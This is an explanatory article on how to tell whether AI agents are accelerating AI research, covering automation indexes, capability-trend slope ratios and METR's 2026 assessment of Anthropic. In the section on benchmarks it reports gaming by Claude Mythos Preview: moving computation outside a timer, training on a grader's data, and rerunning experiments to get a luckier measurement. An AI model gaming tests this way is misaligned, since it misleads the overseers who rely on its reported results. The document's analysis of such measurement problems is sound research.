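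Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and they would need more hours for a job than OpenAI's own staff. Naam also inferred the METR horizons from scores on a capability index, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably. These differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a 16-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean agents can reliably do 16-hour jobs in a real laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of research, because agents that can only do half-hour jobs reliably may still save researchers a great deal of time if there are enough such jobs.

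### Anthropic's automation index

While OpenAI reported tokens and success rates, Anthropic tried to express automation as a share of all its AI research and development. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, called "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to notice a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it.

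In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves roughly 64% on which people and Claude collaborated. Mint reports that none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by using its own models to rate internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. A sample of these records will overstate AI's share of the work if agents document their work more fully than people do. For example, an agent may post a report on every job, while a researcher may spend a morning thinking about what to try next and write nothing down.

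Any such share also depends on how each piece of work is weighted. Suppose the invented laboratory's records for one team show 20 tasks that would take a person an hour each and two projects that would take 40 hours each. Agents lead 15 of the small tasks and neither of the projects. They therefore lead 68% of the work if every item counts equally, but 15% if items are weighted by those hours. Weighting by importance would give another figure.

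Using Claude to rate Claude's work is another problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The model might rate an agent as leading a task when a researcher had already settled the difficult questions in a conversation that left no record. If the ratings were equally inflated in February and August, the 26% would be too high, but the share would still have risen. If the rater or the records changed in between, part of the rise could also be an error. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

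An index can jump while agents improve gradually, even if every task is rated correctly. If a typical task needed ten instructions from a person in February, five in May and one in August, a rater might put it at AL3 on the first two dates and AL4 on the third. If many tasks moved to AL4 at the same time, the share at AL4 would rise steeply over the summer, even though the agents had improved just as much in the spring.

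### How much speed a 26% share implies

Amdahl's law shows what speedup the index might imply, given assumptions about how much faster each kind of work goes. Suppose the shares are weighted by the time the work would take without AI. Claude leads 26% of the work, people collaborate with Claude on 64%, and 10% remains. Suppose also that the work Claude leads goes ten times as fast and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The overall speedup is then 1.8 if the collaborative work goes 1.5 times as fast, and 2.9 if it goes three times as fast.

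Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 64%. In the case with a speedup of 1.8, the total would rise only to 1.9 even if the work that Claude leads took no time. The share of work that Claude leads, which attracted the headlines, is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's speed today. It may be a better guide to next year's speed if agents need less supervision and more of the collaborative work moves up a level.

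Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, welcomed Anthropic's openness but argued that readers were drawing several unsupported conclusions from what it disclosed. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate a task without automating the process around it, and automate a process without making faster progress. Narayanan pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. These teams ship software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

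Narayanan expects the same result when the share of work that Claude leads approaches 100%. AI can take on anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between the tasks. Narayanan also warns that researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances more slowly.

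Narayanan concedes that the software precedent is no guarantee. AI development may differ from it in one important way, because a company can test a new model soon after training it and would notice if more output stopped producing better models, while in most sciences it can take years to see which results mattered. But a quick test would not reveal ideas that were never tried because every agent suggested the same thing.

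Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor these measures. If the evaluators can choose the records and repeat the ratings, they could test for most of the problems above.

### Other measures companies could publish

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which they completed before these disclosures. They distinguish the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and people's oversight of the work. Four of them, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, concern only oversight. The table shows whether each of the other ten could detect a speedup.

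| Measure | Could it detect a speedup? |
|---|---|
| People, AI, and people with AI do the same research tasks | Yes, on those tasks |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Yes, but from all causes together |
| Staff reports of their productivity gains | Yes, but only as staff perceive it |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Only weakly |
| AI's scores on tests of research skills | No, only the potential for one |
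| How researchers divide their time | No, but it helps to calculate one |
| How the company divides its computing among uses | No |
| Compute as a share of research spending | No |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | No |

Chan and colleagues also list test scores and the spread in researchers' performance as possible signs of progress, but both are indirect. Scores can stop being informative when models reach the top of a test. According to Anthropic, scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to the maximum fifteen months later. A wider spread in performance could mean that some researchers get much more from agents than others, but companies find performance hard to measure, and research can look unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough. The number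 of researchers may even rise with automation, because people become more valuable while the work still depends on them.

The amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring research progress, because it tracks efficiency directly. Chan and colleagues warn that efficiency can improve for reasons other than AI, and that the computing needed to reach a score of 50% can fall while the best possible score stays at 75%.

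### The capital share and researchers' time

The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to compute instead of staff and other costs. It should rise as a company pays for agents to do work that people used to do. Suppose the invented laboratory spends $50 million a year on staff and $50 million on compute, a capital share of 50%. If it spends another $25 million running agents, the share rises to 60%. But it would also rise to 60% if the laboratory spent the $25 million on a bigger training run.

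Higher chip prices would also raise the share. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share was already rising before agents could do much of the work, so automation would have to appear as a departure from that trend.

Chan and colleagues also suggest reporting how the company divides its compute. A growing share for running agents internally would point to automation, particularly if it grew faster than the compute for serving customers, which rises with sales. This measure can still mislead, because if agents came to need half as much compute for the same work, automation would appear to fall.

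Anthropic has released a small part of this breakdown. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute, but about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. These figures bear on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research that makes models more capable, another question Chan and colleagues raise. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise.

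A company could track how researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, prompting agents and checking agents' output. Chan and colleagues would consider a shift from doing research to directing agents strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from a computer and would not measure how demanding each hour was. Staff may also object to the monitoring.

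Time records would supply numbers that people using the other methods have to guess, though they would not reveal a speedup by themselves. For example, the share of time that Anthropic's researchers now spend on coding would help determine which elasticity of substitution to use in Kwa's model. The records would also show how much attention agents need, which the formula for task speedup requires. They would not show how researchers divided their time before agents, unless the company had kept similar records then.

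### When automation and speed come apart

Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate most of its research and still be held back by one activity that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of the research. Measured automation would be high without a matching acceleration in progress. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing measured automation.

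Amdahl's law gives the same result. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, raising AI's share from 0% to 50% doubles the speed, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. A limited supply of computers would shrink both gains, but the same change in speed can still correspond to a rise of 50 points on an automation index or of 5. Assuming that a company's research speed rises linearly with its automation index could therefore lead to large errors in either direction.

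As with staff surveys, companies collect the data themselves and have reasons to distort it. Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The paper recommends outside checks and standard definitions, and suggests that governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals.

The choice of measure also affects companies' safety policies. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 policy, which set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model with the same impact as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI could partly assess whether a model meets that threshold from its success rates on realistic tasks, but not from its running time. Anthropic's threshold was two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. To tell whether it has crossed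 that threshold, Anthropic has to measure how fast its models are improving, not how much of the work Claude leads.

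## Reading acceleration from the trend in model capability

If agents speed up an AI company's research, its models should improve faster than they used to. Unlike some other methods, measuring that improvement doesn't require anyone to judge what a line of code is worth or how many hours an agent saved, because wasted work doesn't make a model better. But other changes, such as new staff and larger training runs, also affect the trend. Researchers also need a way to put models from different years on one scale.

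### Putting models on one scale

According to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark covers too short a period to show the trend. To cover a longer period, Epoch AI combines benchmarks, currently 41 of them, in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

This works because many models have been run on several of the same benchmarks. If models that do well on benchmark A do badly on benchmark B, then B is harder, so a model that does well on B gets a high score even if it was never run on A. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. A statistical procedure estimates capability and difficulty together. It resembles item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare students who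 took different exams.

For a related index of math questions, Epoch uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and a model at 150 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 155, the model at 150 should score only 27%. In practice researchers know the scores and work backward to the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best.

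The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores are estimates. For example, o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

### Calculating a slope ratio

A slope ratio is the recent yearly gain on the index divided by the yearly gain in an earlier period. To calculate one, a researcher has to choose the start of the earlier period and the break, which is the point where the earlier period ends and the recent one begins.

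Suppose the earlier period starts with o1, which scored 142.7, the break comes at GPT-5 in August 2025, and the recent period ends with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167 in September 2026. From o1 to GPT-5, the best score rose by 7.3 points in 0.64 years, or 11.5 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose by 17 points in 1.07 years, or 15.8 points a year. The slope ratio is 15.8/11.5, or about 1.4.

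The same published scores can give very different ratios. In this table the recent period always ends with Astra.

| Start | Break | Points a year before the break | Points a year after it | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9.9 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 0.9 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
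| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| o1 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| o1 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 13.4 | 19.2 | 1.4 |

The trend shows a large acceleration if it starts with GPT-4 but a slowdown if it starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The difference comes mostly from a jump in scores in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts that jump in the earlier period, and starting with o1 leaves it out.

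An error in a single score can also change the ratio. If the true score of o1 were at the bottom of its interval, the ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.1, and if it were at the top, the ratio would rise to 1.6. Epoch and Anthropic reduce this problem by fitting a line through all the models that set a record in each period, but they still have to choose where to put the break between periods.

### The public trend since 2024

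Epoch's data show one clear acceleration. The record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, about 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year for older, non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis that fitted a single break in the trend, dated the break to April 2024 and estimated an acceleration of 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

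Agents are unlikely to have caused the change in slope, because experienced developers in METR's trial were still working more slowly with AI in early 2025. According to Epoch, the change coincided with reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning in training. The largest slope ratio in the public data therefore probably comes from a new way of building models, so a slope ratio can't be assumed to measure AI's own contribution.

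Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with more data. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for each kind of model. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

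The exception was an index from the WeirdML benchmark, where a single straight line fit best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to see. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and math, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train for it. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

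The rate has been steady since 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, and the September 2026 analysis gives 14. Between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, the code that Anthropic merged per engineer more than tripled, yet the slope of the public trend did not change. Naam argues that the rate of progress has not kept climbing, and also reads OpenAI's success rates as flat.

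The extra code may have done little for research, or agents may have supplied the extra effort a laboratory needs to keep its old pace as ideas get harder to find. The steady trend in capability fits both explanations, but under the second, progress would have slowed without the agents.

A substantial acceleration could also take some time to show up in the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold growth in effective compute. At that rate, a company that triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency every year gains about 14 points a year, which matches Epoch's trend. If agents double the speed of its algorithmic progress, it gains about 21 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.5.

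After six months, the best model would be less than 4 points above the old trend. For early September 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model ran from 3.3 points below the trend to 5.5 points above it, so a model 4 points above the trend would be within the expected range. The gap would take about nine months to grow beyond the interval.

### Anthropic's doubling rule

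Anthropic has built a capability trend into its safety policy. Under the version in force when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one.

Anthropic counts only acceleration caused by AI. It reasons that hiring or new computers could also trigger a rule based on overall pace, while the danger it wants to catch is a loop in which AI development speeds up AI development. It uses the overall trend as a first check, arguing that if progress has not sped up at all, AI can't have sped it up. This argument fails if something else, such as a shortage of computers, hides AI's contribution.

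The company introduced the check because Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.6 before it, did too well on the older automated tests for them to show what it couldn't do.

For the new check, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to build the Anthropic ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's because few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data. Anthropic keeps only its models that set a record, picks a break point, fits a line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with the break point at each of the three models before the newest one.

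The slope ratios for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier rates are almost the same, so the difference between the ratios comes from the later period. In the second calculation that period lasts only 61 days, so an error of one point in the gain changes the rate by 6 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the later rate would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

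The company also tested whether the result held when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. To check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, it recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

### Why Anthropic said the rule was not met

Even the lowest ratio was close to 2. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

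Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to show the public because the advances are confidential. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Interviews about particular advances can miss indirect help. For example, a researcher may have had a crucial idea without AI but tested it with tools that colleagues built with agents.

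Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the research that went into building it, which could only have used earlier models. The same is true of every model on the day of its release, so the slope can never show that the newest model has crossed the threshold, only that an earlier one did.

Anthropic then argued that a large gain in productivity gives a much smaller gain in progress. Its staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4x with Mythos Preview. Using its own estimate of how progress depends on researchers' output, the company calculated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40x.

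An uplift of 40 is far above the 7.4 needed to double the rate of progress with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labor, if half of normal progress comes from training compute. The required uplift would be 40 only if labor's weight were about 0.3. The difference matters because Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 by October. If they were right, the company had passed its threshold under Greenblatt's weights but was well short of it by its own figure of 40.

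Anthropic said that in the first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, since it checked only the positive claims and would not have found contributions that nobody noticed.

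The four reasons explain away the bend in the trend, but Anthropic based its decision mainly on its judgment that Mythos Preview was nowhere near able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, staff asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing the useful work, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of the same code, to get a better measurement by chance. Of 18 staff who answered a survey, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

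For a while, later models changed these results little. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic drew a trend line through its models up to Opus 4.6 that rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above that line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it set no record and was not included in the slope ratio. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview either. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 matched Claude Mythos 5 at AI research but did not meet the rule for acceleration caused by AI. That October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, counting all causes.

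### A jump or a new trend

Outsiders disagreed from the start about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noted that the model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. On Epoch's index, outside estimates put it at about 161, roughly on trend.

Both descriptions can be true because they compare the model with different things. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model scored 155.0, while Epoch's trend line for the best models from all companies was at 157.1. By the day of the Mythos announcement, the line had risen to about 159.5. The estimate of 161 for Mythos would put Anthropic about a point and a half ahead of the industry's trend, up from about two points behind. That is a leap for Anthropic but an unremarkable record for the industry, so part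 of one company's apparent acceleration may be catching up with the others.

The outside estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because Naam made it by converting Anthropic's own scores. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had tested the model on Epoch's benchmarks. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigning 130 to the improved October 2024 version. This mistake would affect any comparison with Epoch's scores but not Anthropic's slope ratios, because changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same number.

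The two indexes probably also measure somewhat different skills. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on math at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding and agent work matter more for a feedback loop in AI research.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up. Second, the company could have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring later progress forward without sustaining the faster pace. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Third, AI could be learning general skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones, in which case progress would keep accelerating. Fourth, agents could have made Anthropic's researchers three times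 as fast.

He found the fluke and the larger training run most plausible. For agents to be the cause, they would have had to help far more than he thought they did. Greenblatt had estimated the true uplift at about 1.6 rather than 4, and by Todd's estimate an uplift of 1.6 speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line suggests that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size, and perhaps also because Anthropic took longer than usual to evaluate it.

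Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend. On Epoch's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro was only 1.6 points above the line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was only 0.5 points above it in June. This is a lenient test because Epoch included both models when it fitted the line. Astra is a fairer test because its score was not in the data. It scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line's projection for early September and well inside the prediction interval.

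By mid-November 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Epoch AI's page on that model, listed 173 as the best score of any model. The line had projected about 168 for that date, with an interval from 164.5 to 174. Measured from GPT-5, 173 implies a rate of at least 18 points a year, faster than the 14 that Epoch had estimated in September. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds data. For example, it gave Opus 4.7 a score of 155.9 in September and 157 in November. One score near the top of the interval is weak evidence of a new trend, as the Mythos episode shows.

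### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

Part of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. Anthropic found that most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few to measure it with and made its score less certain. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well only near that difficulty. Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

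Under the index's formula, raising a score from 50% to 53% on the benchmark with a difficulty of 140 adds 0.6 points to the estimate of a model's capability. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds 4.7 points, about four months of progress at the recent pace. When a model scores near the top of a test, a few wrong answer keys can therefore change the estimate as much as months of research would. The other benchmarks in the index reduce the error, but only if enough of them are hard.

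Anthropic worried most about which benchmarks to include, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it says is itself a selection effect, since a company tends to track the skills it is trying to improve.

Companies also train models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Models sometimes use shortcuts to raise their scores too. In Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview moved the calculations in a timed program to a part that the timer didn't cover. In another test, it found the data the grader used and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts, but any shortcuts that go unnoticed are counted as progress.

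A single score can also hide which abilities improved. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index to let models differ in more than one way, and the result had four dimensions, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. If a company's agents improve rapidly while its models' scientific knowledge levels off, its single score could follow an ordinary trend, even though agentic ability probably does more to speed up its research.

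### What a point on the scale is worth

Epoch AI describes an index value as abstract on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark results. Fixing the scale at 130 and 150 does not affect a slope ratio, but the spacing between scores is a more serious problem.

Suppose four yearly models score 130, 140, 150 and 160, a steady gain of 10 points a year. Another scale could rank them in the same order but score them 130, 136, 146 and 160, with gains of 6, 10 and 14. The spacing depends on the statistical model's assumption that the chance of a correct answer follows a particular curve. That assumption doesn't mean that each point takes the same amount of research. A steady line means that research is speeding up if points get harder to earn as models improve, and slowing down if they get easier. A slope ratio of 2 on the index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that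 research is going twice as fast.

### Release dates and the lag behind research

Public data include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table does not include Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. At the recent pace, a company that keeps its best model private for six months would have a private score about 7 points above its public one.

Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can look like an acceleration. Suppose a laboratory releases each model six months after finishing it, then shortens the delay to two months over the next year. In that year the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, a slope ratio of 1.33, although the research went no faster. If the laboratory instead becomes more cautious and lengthens the delay, the public trend can hide a real acceleration.

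Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because a company that releases a model every month sets more records than one that makes the same total improvement in two releases a year. Epoch checked for this by interpolating linearly between releases, and its main conclusions held.

New research also takes time to reach a released model. Suppose a laboratory's agents double the speed of its algorithmic progress in January. Researchers collect new ideas until the end of June, train a model over the summer, test its safety and release it in November, about five months after the last idea went in. On the earlier estimate, a model stands out from the trend only after about nine months of faster research. With another five months for training and testing, outsiders would not see a clear break until about 14 months after the agents arrived, and the laboratory would have replaced those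 agents several times by then. The laboratory can shorten its own wait by scoring models that are still in training.

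## The 2026 outside assessment of Anthropic and the problem of attribution

Outsiders can see an acceleration sooner if a company shows them the scores of models it has not released. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR those scores, along with records of its computing power, staffing and internal surveys. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. It wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the speedup AI had caused, and whether anything would soon hold progress back.

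### What METR could see and what it could publish

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, which is funded by donations, but gave it free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR's list of the data, which thezvi reproduces, goes well beyond benchmark scores to include the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, headcount, spending on running agents, code counts for the company and some research teams, and documents about research that AI did on its own. Anthropic's records also link particular advances to particular employees. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones.

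Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration, met with the team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. Their help probably prevented many misreadings, but METR therefore learned how to interpret the numbers largely from people who already had views about them.

Anthropic turned down a few requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR therefore could not check for itself whether a model with a higher score was also more useful for research.

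METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

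The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of the hidden material has several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit them together. Readers might reasonably reach a different conclusion if they could see the material, but METR says they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The public can examine the benchmark estimate in some detail, but has to take the judgments about causes and bottlenecks largely on trust.

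### How much faster the models were improving

METR measured improvement in Anthropic's models with the Anthropic ECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its main analysis, their scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In terms of time, the models seem to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage from METR's report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

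The estimate draws on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. These models have no release dates, but Brinsa notes that the date each became available to most employees can be used to place it on the same timeline as the released models.

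Including the unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Scores from the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate from a higher starting point. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, and they made a lasting change look more plausible to METR. However, three models finished within about four months can't rule out a temporary spurt.

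The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include in the trend or the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies. When METR changed that assumption, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The assumption matters this much because it changes the gaps between scores. In the previous section's example, the same four models gained 10 points every year on one scale and 6, 10 and 14 points on another. Dividing the last year's gain by the average of the two before it gives a slope ratio of 1 on the first scale and 1.75 on the second. At a ratio of 1.1, the low end of METR's alternatives, Anthropic's progress would hardly have sped up.

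The acceleration also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which could make 1.4 too low. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal.

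Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If a more normal rate for the company would have been 20% higher than the one it achieved, the acceleration would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, gives METR's reasons for thinking its estimate may be wrong in either direction. Besides the slow start, the estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect in the real world.

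Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. That range is a judgment based partly on the redacted evidence, not a calculated interval. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the finding significant but says it's unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

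The evidence that changed METR's view was probably substantial, because METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on training compute, so a company would need a striking increase in some other input to speed up noticeably. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's conclusion went against these expectations, but that doesn't make it easier for anyone else to check.

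### Finding the cause

An acceleration in the trend doesn't show what caused it. METR first considered training compute, because companies have long improved their models by training them on more computers. It had data on Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

Training compute growing at its usual rate adds the same amount to the trend each year, so only faster growth could make the trend steeper. METR therefore needed to rule out only an acceleration in training compute, not growth itself. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would require effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year. If algorithmic efficiency still only tripled, training compute would have to grow 27-fold, which anyone with the company's training records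 would notice.

AI may have made Anthropic's algorithms improve faster, but the company also hired people, and it may have had more computers for experiments or found an unusually productive line of research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. The rest of Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

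Hiring probably doesn't explain most of the speedup. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms, and researchers and computers matter equally in improving them, doubling the pace through hiring alone would take nine times as many researchers as the company would normally have had. In practice it would take even more, because large groups duplicate work. METR had the headcount records and would have seen growth on that scale. A few exceptional hires could have a disproportionate effect, which is one reason the records linking advances to particular people were useful.

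METR's best guess, which it calls subjective and very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over the following months. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed.

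Without those reasons, readers can't tell how METR avoided a common mistake in attribution. An analyst who subtracts the effects of every known cause and credits AI with the rest also credits AI with the effects of any cause nobody thought of. Direct evidence, such as a list of important advances and what agents did for each, would avoid this mistake. METR had some evidence of this kind, but the public can't see how much METR relied on it.

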